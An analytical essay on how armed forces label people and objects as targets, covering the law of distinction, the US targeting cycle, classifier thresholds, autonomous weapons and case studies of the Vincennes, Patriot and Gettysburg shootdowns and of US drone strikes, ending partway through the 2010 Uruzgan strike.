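# Classifying people as targets: friend-or-foe labels, lethal force and human judgement

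## What it means to label a person a target

Targeting is how armed forces decide what and whom to attack. US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for action. A building, vehicle or person labelled a target goes on a list of things that soldiers may strike. Staff officers once drew up these lists from paper files, photographs and informers' reports. Software now does a growing share of the sorting. It scores people, recommends targets to an officer or, in some weapons, selects the target and fires.

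Critics hold that labelling people as either targets or non-targets dulls the judgement of those who use the labels, and that other people die as a result. This complaint combines three different faults. The first is a coarse category, where the available labels leave out something that matters. For example, a program that sorts everyone into "fighter" and "civilian" has no separate label for a fighter lying unconscious in a ditch. The second is a wrong label, where the categories are adequate but a case is put in the wrong one, as when an analyst records a baker's delivery van as an ammunition truck. The third is deference, as when an officer notices children's bicycles outside a house listed as a command post but approves the strike because the house is on the list.

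The faults need different remedies. A better camera may help with the van, but it won't help the man in the ditch, because the program has correctly recognised him as a fighter. Deference does harm only when the label is wrong or too coarse, since an officer who approves a correct label without checking it reaches the right result, though by a bad method. A disaster that involves deference will therefore also involve one of the other faults, and it takes some care to work out which of them a reform would address.

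### Lawful targets and protected people

The rule of distinction is a foundation of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. It allows soldiers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule is stated most fully in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Applying the rule to people requires many more than two categories.

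Combatants are the members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. An enemy may attack them at any time for their membership alone, so a conscript asleep in barracks is as lawful a target as one manning a gun. Medical staff and chaplains are protected even though they belong to the same army. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law, includes this among several complications, along with fighters who wear no uniform and civilian vehicles that resemble military ones.

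Under the laws of war, attackers may not aim at civilians unless, and only for as long as, those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance issued in 2009 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over these laws, sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt protected people, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side against the other. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) illustrates the last condition with a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft looks the same on camera whatever its purpose, but a thief who wants the weapons for personal gain is not taking part in hostilities and keeps a civilian's protection from attack, while one who is taking them to the enemy is a lawful target for as long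 as the participation lasts.

Members of non-state armed groups are harder to classify. They are not legally combatants, but if they counted as ordinary civilians between battles, they could fight repeatedly and regain protection from attack each time. Under the 2009 guidance, a person whose lasting role in the group is to fight has a "continuous combat function" and loses civilian protection for as long as that role lasts, even at home. The group's recruiter or bookkeeper remains a civilian under the guidance. The United States does not accept all of the guidance.

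*Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, explains that American units may always defend themselves against a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, soldiers no longer have to observe either one before attacking, and "the basis for engagement shifts from conduct to status". They may attack members of that force on sight, except those who are surrendering or are too sick or wounded to fight. The declaration also changes the mistake a soldier is likely to make, from misjudging what a stranger is doing to misidentifying who the stranger is.

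A fighter who is hors de combat, or out of the fight, may not be attacked. Under Article 41 of the Protocol, this means a fighter who is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. The protection lasts only while the person refrains from hostile acts and does not try to escape, so a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a target. It also covers anyone the attacker *should* recognise as hors de combat, so a gunner's failure to notice is not an excuse by itself.

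Surrender is hard to recognise, though, because there is no single agreed sign for it. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC concludes that only human beings can reliably judge such gestures in context. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disagrees, arguing that the law puts the burden on surrendering soldiers to make their intention clear, so nobody has to guess what they are thinking, and that machines can already recognise raised hands and a dropped rifle. This seems right for clear cases, but it doesn't cover soldiers who are too badly hurt to make any sign.

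### A yes-or-no decision over shifting facts

All these rules end in a crew's choice between firing and holding fire. That choice depends on several separate questions: who the person is, what group he belongs to, what he is doing now and why, and whether he can still fight. Each answer is uncertain and may go out of date.

For example, a villager who belongs to no armed group might lay a mine for the local militia at dawn. Soldiers may attack him while he is laying it. By noon he is back at his own table, a civilian whom they may arrest but not target. His cousin, a full-time militia fighter, is a lawful target at the same table under the ICRC's test. If a shell knocks the cousin unconscious that afternoon, soldiers may no longer attack him either. The ICRC says such changes can happen "within seconds". A list that labels both men "militant" is partly right about each, but it doesn't show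 which of them soldiers may shoot at a given time.

Classifying people as targets or non-targets causes trouble when it happens before the decision to fire, so that the person who has to decide receives the word "target" and none of the facts and doubts that went into it. The yes-or-no decision itself is not to blame, since the law requires one and even a soldier who understood every fact would still have to fire or not.

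### Doubt and the duty to verify

Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools. Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that its object is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time, the resources and the state of the battlefield. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of an American missile strike in 2026, treats reasonably current target data as the minimum. Attackers must therefore gather what information they feasibly can, and presume civilian status if doubt remains.

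The United States adopted the presumption late. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that it existed in customary law. The 2023 edition reversed this position. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, decision-makers must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments. The degree of certainty needed to overcome the presumption is disputed. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who had advised US commanders objected that some doubt almost always exists in targeting. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a tendency to treat the required certainty as one fixed threshold.

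Lawyers judge attackers by the information reasonably available to them when they acted, a principle known as the Rendulic rule after a German general whom a US tribunal tried at Nuremberg. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look before firing, but the law does not require this of a pilot overhead, who cannot do it. An attack on someone falsely labelled a target may therefore be a lawful mistake, so a count of legal violations will understate the number of false labels.

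### The label in the targeting cycle

A US headquarters turns people and places into targets through a six-phase cycle, though staff may repeat phases, overlap them or run them out of order. In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and guidance, including the criteria for identifying targets. These criteria establish the categories before anyone has been singled out, so if the categories are too coarse for the place and the war, the problem begins in this phase.

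Phase two, target development, creates the label. An analyst nominates an "entity", the doctrine's neutral term for anything under consideration, and opens an electronic folder on it. If there is enough supporting intelligence, the entity moves to a list of candidates. A validation board then checks that the candidate meets the commander's criteria and that a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validated targets go on the joint target list or, if special conditions apply, on a restricted list. Hospitals, schools and other protected entities belong on a separate no-strike list. An entity qualifies as a target because of its function for the enemy. The Joint Chiefs' manual on target development, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, gives the example of a front company that qualifies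 because it ships lethal aid for a terrorist network.

Intelligence agencies can also vet a candidate target in this phase, an optional check of whether its folder characterises it properly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the analysts. This is sensible, but it requires someone to estimate the risk of a mistake before anyone looks closely for one, so a target that everyone wrongly considers obvious will not be vetted.

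Many targets are also labelled before a task force receives them. Regional commands maintain target databases and can give a new task force a ready-made list with target folders. Just Security traces the failure behind the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to this phase, when officers reportedly did not check an old database entry against current images.

Phases three and four mostly take the label as given. In phase three, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to bystanders. If an error in phase two led the folder to describe a school as a barracks, that estimate will be too low. In phase four, the staff condense each folder into a brief, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list. Intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

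Phase five, planning and execution, contains the last check before a weapon is used. Its steps are to find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For a planned target, the staff use these steps to confirm or cancel earlier decisions. For a target of opportunity, which turns up during the day's operations, they have to fit all of target development into the time available, and may know the target in less detail. Under the doctrine for the "find" step, the staff may classify something a sensor detects as a target, not a target or "unknown". If it is not a target, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list. If it is unknown, the doctrine tells them to keep looking.

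Soldiers call the central check in this phase positive identification. They commonly use the term to mean a standard of confidence. The card that US ground forces carried into Iraq in 2003, for example, required reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. The Joint Chiefs define the term by method, as identification from a target's observed characteristics, whether by eye, by electronic signals or by friend-or-foe equipment. An identification can meet the Joint Chiefs' definition without meeting the card's standard. A camera may establish that a man is the one in a photograph without establishing that the law permits an attack on him, and people can easily mistake certainty about who he is for certainty that he is a lawful target.

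Phase six assesses whether the strike had the desired effect. This is a weak check on whether the target was labelled correctly, because an assessor looking for damage to a command post will find a ruined building even if it was never a command post.

All of this depends on people with the time to do it, and the Pentagon has been cutting their number. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had removed key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the backlash might lead to the program's partial restoration. The Department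 of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, said that it maintained its civilian-harm policies and kept its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence running through September 2025. Both accounts can be true, because the center could have stayed open with few staff. The deaths alone do not show the effect of the cuts, because the same period included a war with Iran.

### Features, scores and thresholds

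Software that labels targets usually works as a classifier, a procedure that assigns cases to categories based on measured features. Suppose a program monitors a road for vehicles carrying weapons. Its features might be axle load, time of day, speed and where the vehicle stopped. The program has derived a weight for each feature from past vehicles whose cargo was known, and it uses these weights to combine the features into a score between 0 and 100. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the program labels every vehicle whose score reaches it as carrying weapons.

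A labelled vehicle is a true positive if it is armed and a false positive if it is not. An unlabelled vehicle is a false negative, or a miss, if it is armed and a true negative if it is not. In an example with ten passing vehicles, the four armed ones score 91, 84, 72 and 55, and the six unarmed ones score 78, 63, 40, 31, 22 and 10.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
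|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 80 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

No threshold classifies all ten drivers correctly, because the scores of the two groups overlap. At 50, the program detects every load of weapons but also marks two harmless drivers for attack. At 80, it marks none of the six harmless drivers but misses two loads of weapons. Whoever sets the threshold, perhaps months earlier and far from the road, is deciding whose lives to put at risk, and the data can't settle which choice is better. The share of labelled people who are innocent also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of the population that the label truly fits.

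The features a classifier uses need as much scrutiny as its threshold. Axle load is fairly direct evidence of a vehicle's cargo, but no sensor measures why a thief took weapons from a base. A classifier for direct participation in hostilities would therefore have to rely on signs that tend to accompany it. The ICRC holds that such assessments cannot be reduced to numerical values. Even if that view is too strong, a score measures resemblance to earlier cases, while the legal category depends on what this person is doing now.

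Sentries also classify. A soldier deciding whether an approaching car carries a bomb weighs features, applies a threshold, and can make either kind of error. But unlike a program scoring stored data, the soldier can produce new evidence before deciding. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* recommends laying out checkpoints with signs, barricades, loudspeakers and laser pointers, partly because a driver's response to them gives a clue to the driver's intent.

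### Weapons that select and software that advises

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It fires when its sensors register a match with a target profile, a stored pattern such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. Under the ICRC's definition, it need not involve artificial intelligence, so landmines qualify, as do the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. A decision-support system suggests or ranks targets, or filters what the staff see, but people formally decide whether to attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the official definitions and observes that, even in the Pentagon's policy debate, there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

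*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how the two kinds of system cause harm when they mistake a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon that makes this error attacks unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The weapon operates only in the execution phase, whereas decision-support software can be used much earlier, when analysts are still drawing up target lists.

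A person in the loop is a safeguard only if they are able and willing to disagree with the machine. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own critical judgement, can reduce an officer to a passive approver. This danger is characteristic of advisory software. When an unsupervised autonomous weapon fires, no one is there to catch a false match or a profile that is too coarse. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the commander has to judge beforehand that every strike the weapon might make while active would be lawful, without knowing who or what will trigger it.

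One machine can belong to both classes. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages by itself. The crew has the authority to reject a false label in manual mode, but it still needs a reason to doubt the label and enough time to act.

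## Air defence crews that shot down civilian and friendly aircraft

Air defence crews often have only a minute or two to identify what is flying towards them, usually from a screen. American crews using the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot systems shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British strike aircraft and a US Navy jet in 2003, and another Navy jet in 2024. Each time, they believed that an enemy aircraft or missile was attacking. Investigators could later compare what the equipment recorded with what the crews saw and said, which makes it easier to distinguish errors in labelling an aircraft from misplaced trust in the label.

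### What identification friend or foe can establish

All these crews relied on identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or ground battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. The replies come in several modes. Mode 4 is encrypted, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Any aircraft, civilian or military, can reply in Mode 3.

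Despite its name, the system cannot identify a foe. An aircraft that gives no Mode 4 reply may be an enemy, an airliner without Mode 4 equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A crew that treats a missing reply as hostile is making an assumption that is only as reliable as its own equipment and the aircraft's.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian warplanes. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and weapons, had recorded the radar data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared those tapes with the crew's testimony in the Department of Defense's *Investigation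 into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and there were intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, commanders had told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Such guidance reduces the risk of missing a real threat, as the Stark's crew had, but leads to more false positives. Recent challenges also gave the crew reason to expect a military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges that US ships in the Gulf issued in the month before, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

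Flight 655 left at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. A radar operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. At about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus never sent that reply. The supervisor had selected the aircraft near the airport and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. As its symbol moved towards the ship, the IFF reader stayed on the area around Bandar Abbas, because operators had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. Another sailor then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

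| | Aegis tapes | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode 3, code 6760, throughout the flight | Mode 2, code 1100, and Mode 3, code 6675 |
| Altitude about 15 miles away | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| Altitude at launch, 10 miles away | 12,950 feet, climbing | 6,000 to 10,000 feet, descending |
| Speed near the end | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
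| Type of aircraft | None: Aegis could not identify types | F-14 fighter |

The altitude reports are the hardest to explain. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who relayed information about air contacts began to call out a falling altitude whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. He may have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Some testimony may also reflect what happened after the missile struck. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, the airliner's height 33 seconds after the strike, as it fell into the sea.

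Captain Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had a readout on his own console that showed the aircraft climbing, but he passed on the report that it was descending without checking the readout. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the sailors who made the report. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude, so he depended on others to tell him the aircraft's altitude. One of his guns had jammed, and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment across the room. When an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

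The crew also treated the airliner's silence as evidence that it was hostile. They broadcast repeated warnings, but those on the military channel addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and those on the civilian channel did not make clear which aircraft they meant. The pilot was busy with take-off and two control centres, and probably wasn't monitoring that channel. Because the crew addressed some of the warnings to a fighter, the false label helped to produce the silence that seemed to confirm it.

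Eighteen miles away, sailors on the frigate USS Sides followed the same aircraft and judged it to be a pilgrim flight. Their captain considered it no threat, partly because of its course and the absence of fighter radar signals. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight, but he and his crew got the answer right from much the same data.

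In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how military cadets use machine advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They present this as a case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good machine advice, which researchers have also measured in experiments. The Department of Defense investigation does not support their account. Aegis correctly measured the altitude, speed and transponder code, all of which fitted an airliner, but it did not identify the aircraft, so the crew had no correct label to reject. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The mistake began when the crew trusted an IFF readout too much, and most of them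 then overlooked good data and trusted one another.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this, and argued that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", which Rogers had to treat in the same way. If Crowe was right, the coarse category was also to blame, because it combined "unidentified" and "hostile" in one label. But Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles against what he believed was an F-14, which suggests that the label alone was not enough to make him fire and that the later reports influenced his decision.

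The errors persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew that shot down the British Tornado had the opposite problem, because their equipment mislabelled the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the crew's own radar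 appeared to be the target.

The computer sorted tracks by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The system's categories were adequate in this case because it had separate labels for aircraft and missiles, but its rule for sorting between them was too loose, so it labelled the Tornado a missile.

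The crew that shot down a Tornado jet saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated it and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the jet's pilot and navigator. The rules of engagement allowed this, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence.

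The crew lacked information that might have given them reason to doubt. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted Mode 1 code, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring unit and lacked wider information about friendly flights. The board thought this information would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

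The Army had trained its Patriot crews not to wait, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not include the warnings. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft were being positively identified in exercises and recommended running the system manually.

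After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to restore human control over firing. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

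Hawley's two accounts differ slightly. In the earlier one, the F/A-18 was misclassified as a ballistic missile, but in the later one the system had labelled a missile that did not exist and the jet was in the way. In that version, nobody ever judged whether the F/A-18 was a target. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

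The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, blamed poor Mode 4 performance, weak links between air defence units, and an operating philosophy designed for heavy missile attacks. But in the Iraq campaign, Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Hawley notes that US Patriot units made only eleven engagements in the whole campaign, so 18 percent of them hit friendly aircraft. The same two losses amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, which might look like an excellent error rate in a trial. When genuine targets are this rare, even a tiny false-positive rate among friendly flights can mean that a large share of the targets crews shoot at are friendly.

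The board's task force also recorded a case in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

Some of the same weaknesses reappeared two decades later. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that, according to the Navy's investigation, crew members on watch aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the Gettysburg fired a missile at each. One crew ejected before a missile destroyed their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

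According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew had identified the lost jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been dropping out. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group. Investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, so the crew attributed the absence of a friendly signal to the jets rather than to their own faulty equipment. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us".

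The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. In 1988, Fogarty's team had found that Rogers acted prudently. The findings differ partly because the two investigations used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had used, much of it false, while the Gettysburg's investigators judged the decision against all the information available to its captain. Rogers would have been harder to excuse under that stricter standard, since the correct altitude was on a console beside him.

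One shootdown can't show how often such errors happen, especially in a campaign that involved more than 30 US warships. Air Force Times and TWZ don't report whether software or a sailor first labelled the jet a missile, so it is unclear whether this crew resembled the one on the Vincennes or the one in Kuwait. But the IFF problem affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

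### More human control, or less

In hindsight, the crew of the Vincennes should have trusted their machine more and the Patriot crew should have trusted theirs less, but this gives little guidance to a crew that does not yet know whether its machine is right.

Fogarty's opinion about the Aegis data is the best evidence that less human control might have saved Flight 655, but the outcome would have depended on the automatic system's rule for when to fire. A rule that took account of the steady climb might have spared the airliner. If the system had instead fired on any "assumed enemy" that kept approaching and did not respond to warnings, it would have killed the same people, perhaps sooner, since Rogers waited past the 20-mile point at which he had planned to shoot.

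Increasing human control has also had mixed results. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but almost no other information to check the screen against. Under the standby arrangement that followed, a person made the final decision, but this failed in the same campaign because the officer misunderstood what his order would do. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they did not fire at anything else either, and Hawley says it was luck that no more ballistic missiles came. He also doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems, a job one general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

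The official recommendations included both more automation and more operator control. Fogarty's team asked the Navy to investigate automating the step that had gone wrong on the Vincennes, so that the IFF reader would follow the selected aircraft, and to reconsider showing altitude on the large screens. The Defense Science Board wanted to give Patriot operators more control, repair Mode 4 and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. These proposals are compatible, because most of them would give a crew better grounds for accepting or rejecting a label. They would do less about the shortage of time. The Patriot crew would probably have spared the Tornado by waiting, but the delay could have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

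## Drone crews that judged people from video

American drone crews often watched the same people for hours before anyone fired, so lack of time cannot explain their mistakes. Before strikes in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, US forces grew more certain over hours of video that the civilians they were watching were the enemy. People chose the labels and passed them on, and no software recommended the targets, so the two strikes show how labelling can go wrong without AI.

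### Signature strikes and "military-age males"

The United States has killed many people without knowing who they were. MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012) distinguishes "personality strikes" on known individuals from "signature strikes" on unidentified men whose characteristics officials associate with terrorism. The government kept its criteria secret. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave his version in an interview that appears in Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013): "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". He added that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting". A former military official claimed that the CIA killed most of the people on its target list without knowing they were there. If so, signature strikes did kill some real militants, but the claim doesn't show how many other people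 died with them.

Officials also disagreed about how to count the dead. Becker and Shane (2012) reported in *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant, unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death. According to ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, this method allowed John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, to say in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. Some officials objected. "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are," said one quoted by The Intercept (2014).

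Counterterrorism officials defended the counting method. When Type Investigations (2013) asked whether President Obama considered all military-age males in a strike zone legitimate targets, a White House spokesman declined to answer specifically, but said that the government acted lawfully and took "extraordinary care" to avoid unintended consequences. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, replied that its troops never attacked people just for being of military age, only for a hostile act or hostile intent. ISAF also claimed that it had never targeted and killed a military-age male who later turned out not to be an insurgent, but the Uruzgan strike contradicts this.

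The counting rule would have made mistakes harder to detect, though it does not prove that age and sex were enough to make a man a target, because it applied to people who were already dead. If officials count every dead man as a combatant by default, they will record very few mistaken killings of men, even when crews kill the wrong ones. Captures allow a better check. Type Investigations cites an analysis by the journalist Gareth Porter, who found that within days, US forces released more than 80 percent of the alleged Taliban fighters they captured in special operations raids, because they were innocent civilians. The people killed in such raids may have differed from those captured, but nobody can tell from a count that treats every dead man as a combatant by default.

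According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, US doctrine does not define "military-age male", which soldiers shorten to MAM. Type Investigations puts the number of Afghan men aged 15 to 64 at about 8.7 million. Very few of them were insurgents, so the label was almost no evidence that a particular man was one. The category is too coarse because it records only age and sex but suggests a fighter. An Army handbook later warned soldiers that the term implied that the people it described were "legitimate targets".

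### The Uruzgan strike

US forces justified the Uruzgan attack as self-defence, so it wasn't strictly a signature strike, but it also began with suspicion of unidentified people. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to search for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted calls for fighters to gather against them. A gunship then found vehicles a few miles away, driving south towards the village.

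Only the vehicles' location connected them to the intercepted calls. But the team's air controller, who directed aircraft for the ground commander, told the gunship's crew that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues from this and later exchanges that the Americans had already decided to attack and were gathering evidence to make the attack permissible.

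Most of that evidence passed through a Predator drone's crew in Nevada, who spoke to the controller by radio. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same pictures and typed their assessments to the crew. The screeners had no direct link to the controller, so the ground commander depended on the crew to pass on what the screeners saw. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) published the official record of the crew's conversations after a Freedom of Information Act request. The record makes it possible to follow what happened to the screeners' assessments.

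The crew first looked for weapons. When their infrared camera showed cold patches on the men's chests, the pilot said that such men had been wrapping their weapons in their clothes so nobody could identify them. After that, the crew could treat the absence of visible weapons as evidence of concealment. They also used "PID" (positive identification) to mean spotting a weapon, not establishing that the target was lawful. Rifles were common in Afghanistan, even among civilians and off-duty Afghan soldiers, so confirming a rifle would not have shown that the men were lawful targets.

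The screeners soon reported children. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Geographical Imaginations' reconstruction from the investigation's files, compares the screeners' messages with what the crew passed on.

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the crew told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 to 05:38 | At least one child, then two children | "Two possible children" |
| 07:10 | Vehicles leaving the area, too far from US forces to be outflanking them | Nothing about this assessment |
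| From 07:38 | Two children, later revised to one adolescent | "Two possible children", then early teens, then one adolescent |

The pilot later told investigators that the crew added "possible" when they were unsure of a screener's report. At the time, he complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. When he read that a child was helping the men load a vehicle, he said this made the child "guilty".

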